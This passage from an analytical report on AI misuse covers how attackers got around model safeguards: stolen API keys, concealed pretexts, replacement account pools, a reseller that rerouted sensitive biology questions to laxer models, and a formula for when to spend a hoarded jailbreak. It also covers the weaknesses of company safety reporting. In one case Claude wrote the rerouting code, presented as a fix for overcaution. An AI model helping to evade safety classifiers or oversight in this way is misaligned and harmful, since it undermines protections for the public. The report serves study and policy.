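| Dating-app studio with fake profiles | Almost never refused, because the chats looked like ordinary role-play | Had no need to adapt | More paid staff |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Did not cut off access for a month | Used only stolen access | A team, or fewer targets |
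| Gang seeking an unreleased Claude model | Kept the gang out | Tried more than a dozen routes | Models already on sale |

A refusal can help without stopping the attacker, as it did in the propaganda case. The operation wanted to draw the security forces' attention to particular people, and the refusal kept their names out of that piece of text. In the sum, this lowered the damage D but did not change the number of attempts.

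The dating-app fraud is much harder to refuse, because no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people who thought the personas were real. The studio already paid real people to appear on video calls, so without Claude it could have hired more people to write the messages, at a higher cost per victim. Florêncio and Herley's equation implies that some victims would then not have been worth pursuing.

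The hacktivist and several data thieves avoided account checks by stealing honest customers' API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use an AI model. Thieves linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, took keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks. A stolen key saves the thief money, can be resold, and makes the activity look like the owner's. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. An identity check on new customers can't stop this, because the account belongs to a real customer who would pass it. A classifier still examines every request, no matter whose key is used.

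Most criminals ask for more routine help. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds used Claude to help write malware, and only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. The attackers' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score (a correlation of 0.28), which agrees with Murray and colleagues' finding that neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefit more from AI. The skill measure is rough, though, because Claude graded it from the attackers' prompts.

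OpenAI's reports describe similar habits. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found criminals fitting AI into their existing routines, including a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors. It also describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that sounded more engaging and less foreign. Translation software could have done part of this. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some attackers use different companies' models at different stages of their work, so one company's refusal may hinder them very little.

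Attackers can also reveal information that helps defenders stop them. Google's threat researchers reported in November 2025 that an Iranian hacking group had asked Gemini for help with a script and included the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. If Gemini had refused the group's requests from the start, Google might never have seen either.

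The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up the hacking cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic agrees that none relied on a wholly new technique, but says that individuals did what would have taken a team a year earlier. That is plausible for the hacktivist, who carried out the break-ins and also built a search engine for stolen personal data. But Anthropic is judging the power of its own product, and it did not see what the same person could have done with another model.

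### Weapons engineers and virologists

Some users in the September 2026 report resemble skilled specialists more than criminals. A group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through because the group hid what the software was for. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic then banned the accounts it could link to the group. By then the group had already built simulation software that ran offline without Claude, so the ban probably slowed the programme but didn't end it.

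The clearest sign that a safeguard reduced uplift comes from a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, and the researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and far less than a stronger model would have given. It doesn't report whether the researcher also used another company's model, which might have provided the help these models didn't.

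In another case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus might spread more easily and evade immunity. The block led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The company banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

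The operator then changed the service to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, and added an automated test that failed if such a question reached Claude. The classifier was very effective at keeping Claude out of the riskiest part of the work, but the work continued using a competitor's models. Claude had written much of the rerouting code, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals, and it still gave editorial help with the research.

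These were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. Similar research can lead to vaccines. But they had laboratories and training, which the novices in the human trials lacked, so their behaviour suggests how a specialist with worse intentions might act. Anthropic's biological classifiers are mainly designed to keep novices from making known weapons, so they did little to hinder two other researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins in state-supported programmes. The company concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it had vetted.

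Developers of rival AI models respond to safeguards in much the same way. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities by training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Fable's safeguards displaced a well-funded organisation to the next best model it could get.

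### Lone attackers

On 1 January 2025 a man killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that he used Meta's AI-enabled smart glasses to prepare and carry out the attack. Such glasses also record video, but he could have filmed the street with a phone, so no refusal or classifier would have made much difference to him.

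The same day, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him information already public on the internet and warned him against illegal activity. If so, the safeguard did not stop or slow him, but he could have learned about as much from a search engine. His military training also makes him a poor example of a novice.

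The man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California in 2025 had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities and to ask about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* Neither request would help anyone light a fire, and blocking them would mostly affect people with harmless reasons for asking. The article says it is often hard to know how attackers used AI because security agencies don't release the details. However, an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that chat logs increasingly appear in court filings. For this type of attacker, chat logs may be more useful to police after an attack than refusals are in preventing one.

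Research by Broekaert and Webber, cited in Small Wars Journal, found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. Some increase was inevitable, because as more people use chatbots, more plotters will too, whether or not the chatbots help. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and these cases are consistent with that. None of the three attackers is known to have got anything from a model that he couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

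### Cases that leave no record

Novices who give up after a refusal never appear in court files or threat reports. Because every published case involves someone who made at least some progress, these cases make safeguards look less effective than they are.

Companies also filter the evidence by reporting only the attackers they catch. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with an attack. With a strong safeguard, 900 give up at the first refusal, 100 get some help, and the company catches 30. With a weak safeguard, all 1,000 get help, and the company again catches 30. Its annual report would contain 30 cases either way.

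Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because they had enough detail about each. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but accept that better detection may have contributed. In the September 2026 report, the only misuse involving Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, was one copying campaign. The models' safeguards may explain this, but so may their restricted or recent release, or other misuse may have gone unnoticed.

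Interviews can find people no company caught, but they miss anyone who is still in the group or won't talk. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich said that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and that people still needed a lot of persuading to trust her. Those who agreed to talk may have exaggerated, or repeated what commanders wanted fighters to believe about the new technology. Members of two rival factions described similar units and training, which supports their accounts. But a group that tried chatbots, met refusals and went back to its old methods would be a less obvious subject for a study.

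The absence of any AI-assisted mass-casualty attack is even harder to interpret. Suppose five groups a year attempt one and each has a 2% chance of success. The chance of ten years without a successful attack would be 36%. If a safeguard halved each group's chance of success to 1%, that figure would rise to 61%. Ten years without a successful attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the safeguard works, since that outcome is less than twice as likely with the safeguard as without it. The models that worry developers most have existed for much less than ten years.

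### Whether attackers are saving their best jailbreaks

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that attackers may have stronger methods than anyone has seen. Over time, a jailbreak becomes less likely to work, because companies improve their safeguards and other people find and report the same weakness, but it also becomes more valuable, because models improve. If using a jailbreak makes the company more likely to discover it, a patient attacker may do better to wait.

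The essay turns this into a simple model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months in which its chance of still working halves, and let τ be the number of months in which models double in capability. Each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and the best time to wait is

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

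or zero if that is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from estimates by the evaluation group METR of how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling. At that rate the formula gives these results:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Gain over using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | Almost none |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 22% |
| 12 months | 13 months | 90% |

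The half-life is a guess. The essay cites an estimate that undisclosed flaws in ordinary software have a median life of about five years, but AI companies can retrain a classifier without waiting for customers to install anything.

The model also covers only a single use of the jailbreak. An attacker who could use it repeatedly would lose nothing by starting now, unless the early use gave it away. The best time to use it also depends on how long the attacker expects to last. If a gang has an even chance of being arrested or falling apart every six months, a jailbreak with a six-month half-life is effectively worth half as much to it after three months, so the gang would do best to use it almost at once. State-backed teams are the most likely to hold a jailbreak back, because they can expect to still exist in ten years. Lone attackers and most criminals have little reason to wait.

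The attackers in the company reports mostly relied on weaker models, stolen keys, false pretexts and rival products. They may have been saving stronger jailbreaks for later, or they may not have needed them. The lack of strong jailbreaks in the record can't count against the theory that attackers are saving them, because the theory predicts it, as with the unfalsifiable security claims Herley describes. The theory would be more useful if it predicted a burst of serious misuse soon after the release of a much more capable model, using jailbreaks that also work on earlier models. Developers could check for this by trying each newly discovered jailbreak on their older models. In the meantime, the possibility that attackers are holding back is a good reason not to treat today's attacks as the worst that a state could manage.

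### Bans and the supply of accounts

The persistent groups in these cases usually got around refusals. Monitoring ended GTG-1002's access to Claude and uncovered the Yemeni engineers. Against such groups, detection and bans may matter more than refusals, as long as banned accounts are hard to replace.

If an account lasts L days before a ban and takes R days to replace, the attacker has access L/(L + R) of the time. An account that lasts 30 days and takes 3 to replace gives access 91% of the time. The company can cut that to 50% by banning the account after 3 days or by making a replacement take 30. An attacker with spare accounts ready has an R of almost zero, so bans barely reduce their access.

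Large organisations keep spare accounts in case some are banned. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and that when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Few terrorist groups could maintain that many accounts, but they could buy access from the same resellers as other customers. Boko Haram's contacts abroad already helped with its accounts and subscriptions.

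In the worked example for Clymer and colleagues' formula, replacing four banned accounts at 3 days each had little effect on how many organised groups finished. Each replacement would have to take about 31 days to halve that number, but the chikungunya platform's operator returned within a few days.

Identity checks could delay attackers for longer. Anthropic can now require them when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It also tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them all together. Determined criminals can get around these measures too. One gang described in Anthropic's report had automated ways to pass or hijack identity checks at other companies, and attackers can use API keys stolen from legitimate customers, who would pass the checks.

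Bans are useful partly because the investigations behind them produce information. Anthropic shared what it learned about the chikungunya platform with governments and with other AI companies whose models were affected. The operator could buy new accounts, but it couldn't undo that disclosure. The investigation began with a blocked request, so a refusal that doesn't stop a persistent group can still be useful if someone looks into who sent the request.

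## What company safeguard reports reveal and leave out

Developers have evidence that nobody else can collect. They can see every request, every ban and every jailbreak that testers report, and they can run a model with its safeguards switched off. They publish some of this evidence in blog posts, risk reports and system cards (documents that accompany a new model). They choose what to include, knowing that customers and regulators will read it.

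### Which attackers the reports name

Anthropic is most specific about attackers in its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One describes someone with a basic technical background, and the other a well-resourced team that lacks rare experts. Its two tiers for hacking instead describe what the model can do. A Tier 1 model gives useful help with known techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone and develop new kinds of attack. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and says it is getting closer to Tier 2. This rating roughly indicates how much human labour the model can replace, but not whether the safeguards should stop a teenager, a ransomware gang or an intelligence service.

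OpenAI also defines its hacking levels by ability. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" because, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had published its own model's card two days earlier. The blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026) notes that the two models performed similarly on the benchmarks they shared, yet OpenAI chose its most alarming label and Anthropic chose its lower tier. A regulator comparing the labels would learn mostly how each company defines them.

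A company can also cite one type of attacker to justify a safeguard it built for another. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. But Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and the post describes no test that resembles an attack by a state. Readers could easily conclude that the classifiers would stop such an attack.

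Both companies treat some users differently. Anthropic still lets anyone use Fable but requires organisations to apply for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *path to astra* says that only a group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high risk. A refusal rate measured on an ordinary account would therefore understate how often Astra refuses a flagged user, at least until that user opens a new account.

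### Results with and without safeguards

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish both pre-mitigation results, which show what a model can do with its safeguards off, and post-mitigation results, which show what an attacker can get from it with the safeguards on, for every model.

Suppose two models each give dangerous help on 2% of test requests with safeguards in place, so their post-mitigation results are identical. Without safeguards, one would help on 4% and the other on 80%. If someone published a universal jailbreak that left the models' abilities intact, the first would give dangerous help twice as often and the second forty times as often. In the sum from the first section, results without safeguards help to estimate u, the uplift a model could give. Comparing them with the post-mitigation results helps to estimate s, the share of attempts in which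 the safeguard blocks that help.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* tried the idea on four older models. FAR.AI had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so it measured their knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a weapon might type.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
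|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

FAR.AI set arbitrary limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with dangerous requests at similar rates, but o1 knew much more chemistry, so its developer was relying much more on its safeguards.

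Testing a model with all its safeguards and again with none can still miss a weak layer. OpenAI gave SecureBio three versions of GPT-6.2 Astra: the full product, one with no biological safeguards, and one with refusal training but no classifiers. SecureBio found the gap in the refusal training only because it had the third version.

The three versions also correspond to different attackers. Casual users and most novices face the full product. An organised group that has bought a way past the classifiers faces only the refusal training. A state-backed team that steals the model's files can train the refusals away, so the version without safeguards is the best guide to what that team could use.

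Readers therefore need to know which version of a model produced a figure. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its Astra card without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the results probably overstate what an attacker would get. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure ability and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public can get, and it says throughout which one it used. But it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and more permissive safeguards in another. Mythos 5.1 also refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. If it declined part of an ability test, its score would understate its ability. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which avoids this problem.

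Good test results for safeguards apply only where those safeguards run. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI tested its public safeguards retrospectively and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. That may be correct, but those safeguards evidently weren't protecting Hugging Face at the time. Similarly, the published tests of Anthropic's biological classifiers did not apply to the contractor platforms where the classifiers did not run for almost a year.

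### What the usual figures measure

OpenAI's refusal rate for hacking jailbreaks is accurate but can be misleading. According to *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key*, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test for known jailbreaks uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to beat past GPT models, and OpenAI warns that older models naturally do worse on such a set.

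Selecting prompts this way can make a new model look more robust than an old one when it isn't. Suppose each model fails on 10% of all jailbreaks, and their failures are independent. If the test contains only prompts that beat the old model, the old model will refuse none of them and the new one will refuse 90%. Astra's real improvement is therefore probably smaller than the rise from 59% to 91.5% suggests. As a useful precaution, OpenAI had half of the prompts written by an attacker model that played no part in Astra's training. That tests whether the training also works on an unfamiliar attacker, but it doesn't remove the bias against older models.

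A second test in the card is closer to what a determined attacker would do. Automated attackers talk to the model and change their approach based on its answers. OpenAI gives them n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI then plots the pass rate against n. The low end of that curve resembles a casual user who tries once or twice, while the high end resembles a determined novice or an organised group with software to automate the work. The curve is more useful than a single average, though it doesn't account for attackers' skill or money.

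When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. In its August update on biology, Anthropic says it rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. It also says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for that. Suppose 10,000 biology requests a day were diverted before the update, and 10 of them came from dangerous people. An 85% cut would leave 1,500 diverted requests, which could include all 10 of the requests from dangerous people or none of them.

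*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique behind Fable 5's suspension in over 99% of cases. The article gives a catch rate only for that technique, so the figure is good evidence about attackers who copy it but almost none about attackers who invent another.

| Figure | A published example | Attackers it informs on | How it can mislead |
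|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking jailbreaks | Novices who reuse known jailbreaks | The prompts were written to beat older models |
| Classifier catch rate | Over 99% for one technique against Fable 5 | People who copy that technique | It leaves out every other technique |
| Red-team hours | 1,700 hours against Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, with no complete success | Novices, and groups that hire a jailbreaker | Many beginners and one expert can record the same total |
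| Bounty results | Four people got answers to all eight questions in Anthropic's 2025 public test | Hobbyists and hired jailbreakers | People who prefer to sell or save a jailbreak stay away |
| Share of traffic blocked | 0.05% of real traffic, for the same two-stage classifiers | Hardly any; it mainly reflects honest customers | A classifier that misses every attacker would also block very little |
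| Time to patch | 7 days between SecureBio's first findings and OpenAI's updated versions | Anyone who might use a leaked jailbreak | The clock starts when a tester reports the flaw, not when an attacker finds it |
| Repeat offenders after bans | Alibaba moved to a second pool after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts | Organised groups and state-backed teams | A company counts only the returns it recognises |

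The examples of patching and repeat offenders each come from a single episode, and OpenAI made the patch while preparing for release. Regular statistics would be much more informative. If a company published how long jailbreaks usually last after launch and what share of banned groups return within a month, outsiders could estimate how much access a persistent group keeps. Anthropic's count of successful appeals against bans doesn't help with this estimate because it concerns honest users.

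Comparing a company's new system card with its last one is often a mistake. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test data change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable unless it has rerun the older model. These reruns sometimes show that the newer model does worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with stating plainly in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, that jailbreak resistance had got worse. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the new models refuse. That could raise the refusal rate on requests that don't use a jailbreak without making the models much harder to jailbreak, so a reader would want to see both results after the change.

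### The 2025 critique and what has changed

Until about May 2025, the leading companies argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities in biology. Over the next few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might have them. From then on, their case for safety depended on safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* examined whether those safeguards were good enough. The companies said their models could substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons, so the companies had to keep extremists from getting this help through a user account and from stealing the models' files.

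AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their classifiers were robust, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing, and its report didn't mention that it used classifiers to block harmful answers. xAI said it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were. It also said its model answered no harmful requests by default and 1% of them when jailbroken, but AI Lab Watch noted that the model answered direct requests about making a nerve agent. AI Lab Watch acknowledged that xAI might have deliberately built narrow filters that worked well on a few subjects.

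Outside testers have since supplied some of the missing evidence. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests indicated that Google and xAI had working filters for biology, but their models were easy to jailbreak in other fields. These results don't contradict xAI's 1% figure, which came from an older model and unspecified jailbreaks, but they suggest it had very little predictive value.

Another of AI Lab Watch's doubts turned out to be well founded. It had written that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate when enabled, but that outsiders could not tell whether they were always enabled. At the time, Anthropic's biological classifiers were already missing from the contractor platforms.

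The critique was harsher about theft of model files. It used five security levels that correspond to RAND's tiers of hackers, and argued that the third level, protection against criminal groups, was appropriate for 2025's models. Google DeepMind claimed only the second level. Anthropic claimed to be safe from organised criminals and corporate spies, but just before its standard took effect, it excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model's files. OpenAI gave no details at the time, but its Astra card now describes encryption and tighter access controls for the model's files, which at least narrows the gap.

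*Mind the Mitigation Gap* found other omissions. Anthropic had reported the abilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and had given no results with safeguards on. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Of the Chinese developers, Alibaba had published basic results with safeguards on for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation of its R1 model. Anthropic's newest model cards report results both with and without safeguards.

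DeepSeek published a safety assessment in September 2025 with its paper on R1 in the journal *Nature*. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate and said that an added risk-control system made it much better. The comparison is useful, but the added system covers only DeepSeek's own service. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without that system.

In their 2025 policies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all wrote that their safeguards might depend on what rivals did. If another company released an equally dangerous model without similar protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI would loosen its safeguards only if overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These clauses make the marginal-risk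 argument company policy. They are a concern for combined risk because one competitor with weak safeguards could lead all three companies to loosen theirs.

### Why companies hold details back

Some secrecy is justified. If a company published a working jailbreak before it had a fix, a novice could use it the same day. A list of the subjects a classifier tends to miss would help attackers nearly as much.

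Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, accept this but argue that current secrecy goes much further. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, and both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even jailbreaks that have already been fixed, unless the company consents. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer and finding. A tester who finds that a jailbreak also works on a rival's model may not be free to warn the rival. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

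Companies have some reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak even after fixing it, because it may still work on another company's model or on an open-weight model that nobody can patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal accounts for this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed.

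Anthropic already allows more than that for hacking. After the government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme that anyone can use without a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies what they find, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the hacking channel is open while the biology one is closed more because of outside pressure than any difference in danger. Biological jailbreaks may also be harder to discuss safely, since defenders can't repair people's immune systems the way they patch software, but that wouldn't justify withholding the number of jailbreaks testers found.

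Companies may also fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's own record of the risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives the developer a reason not to acknowledge reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced clear guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain that, but so could having too few staff to handle the messages.

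Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs users to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no promise of a response. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

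Much of what companies withhold would be of little use to an attacker. If a company disclosed that testers reported twelve serious jailbreaks in a quarter and that it fixed half of them within nine days, an attacker would learn roughly how long a new jailbreak might last. The attacker could easily discover that anyway by using one.

### Checking claims without publishing the details

Confidential review lets a few outsiders see information that the public can't. SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra changed the product, which is better evidence of the review's value than a favourable verdict would have been. SecureBio could later describe the flaw it had found in public without revealing anything dangerous.

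Readers have to take other reviews more on trust. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. For one outside assessment, of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it gave the evaluation group METR ten working days of access, answers to a questionnaire, and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also relied on a source that it could not disclose. That assessment didn't concern misuse, but readers couldn't fully check a confidential review of safeguards either. The company would also choose the reviewer and set the deadline, so Anderson's worry about vendors who shop for lenient laboratories would apply here too.

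An independent clearinghouse could reduce that problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want one that would take in jailbreak reports all year, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected company and the relevant government agencies at once, and allow publication after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software security since 1988, passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned and publishing advisories after a fix. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same system, but it depends on companies choosing to respond.

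The clearinghouse would also publish summary statistics for each model on how often people found jailbreaks, how severe they were, and how long the company took to fix them. These statistics could mislead. If one company pays well for reports and receives 40 in a year, while another doesn't answer its email and receives 2, the second would look twenty times safer. Publishing the number of testers and the hours they spent would make the comparison much fairer, and separating jailbreaks by the skill and money they required would show which attackers could have used them.

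Companies grade the reports themselves, often by rules outsiders can't see, and have a reason to grade leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company's leaders overruled the expert, that would appear in the published totals.

Governments can test things that a bounty programme can't. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends giving AI security institutes access to models without safeguards, under strict security. The British and American institutes had that kind of access when they compared leading American models with Kimi K3. Governments also employ weapons scientists and know from intelligence work how rival states operate, so they are best placed to test safeguards against state-backed teams. But those are the findings they are most likely to classify, so a company might cite a government test that readers can't examine.

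Outside graders rely mainly on public information, but they can at least compare how much companies disclose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. A C+ means that a company's tests vary in validity and involve little external input. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades measure the quality of a company's risk assessments, not the strength of its safeguards.

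### What the law makes companies disclose

Three sets of rules now cover these reports. Two already apply, in the European Union and California, and Anthropic has written a single compliance framework for both.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The report describes the risks, the evaluations, the safeguards and their limitations, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also assess whether attackers could get around the safeguards, and in many cases must use independent evaluators. It has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove anything from the summary that would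 weaken a safeguard or expose commercial secrets.

For model theft, the code requires companies to state which outsiders and insiders their security should stop. For misuse, it calls for testers who are about as good at drawing out a model's abilities as realistic attackers would be. This implies that someone has thought about who those attackers are, but the code doesn't require separate results for each type of attacker.

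California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use third parties to check whether the safeguards work. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what they redacted and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

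California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This exception lets a company discount an answer that is already in a textbook, but not one merely because a competitor's chatbot would also give it. That is the right choice for a law that applies to many companies, because standards drift when each developer compares itself only with its rivals.

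New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Neither state requires companies to report a refusal rate, the number of hours spent testing, how long it takes to patch a flaw, or results by type of attacker. A company could comply with both laws, and with the public part of the EU code, by publishing one overall figure covering all attackers, from amateurs to foreign governments. The AI Office is in a better position than the public to ask for a breakdown because it receives the fuller report.

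## The Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

Disclosure laws don't settle how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this, and for almost three weeks nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5.

### The release and its safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. In the month before launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its launch documents that breaking the safeguards against hacking was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

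Fable 5's classifiers sort hacking requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network, are also routine work for professional security testers. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses include debugging and installing security updates. Anthropic wanted to block the first two groups. It also blocked many requests in the other two that it thought were probably harmless. It calls these extra blocks the safety margin. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests that look innocent, but it also turns away more honest users. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's.

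When the margin is wide, a jailbreak may get an attacker very little. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which mostly reach requests inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. The distinction is sensible, but because Anthropic decides where the margin ends, it can also use the distinction to answer any embarrassing report.

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots that appeared to show it helping with hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic added that talking the model out of a refusal doesn't switch off the classifiers, which run separately. The claim about which model answered is plausible, since Opus 4.8 takes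 over when Fable's classifiers block a request, but only Anthropic has the records to check it.

### Four days from launch to shutdown

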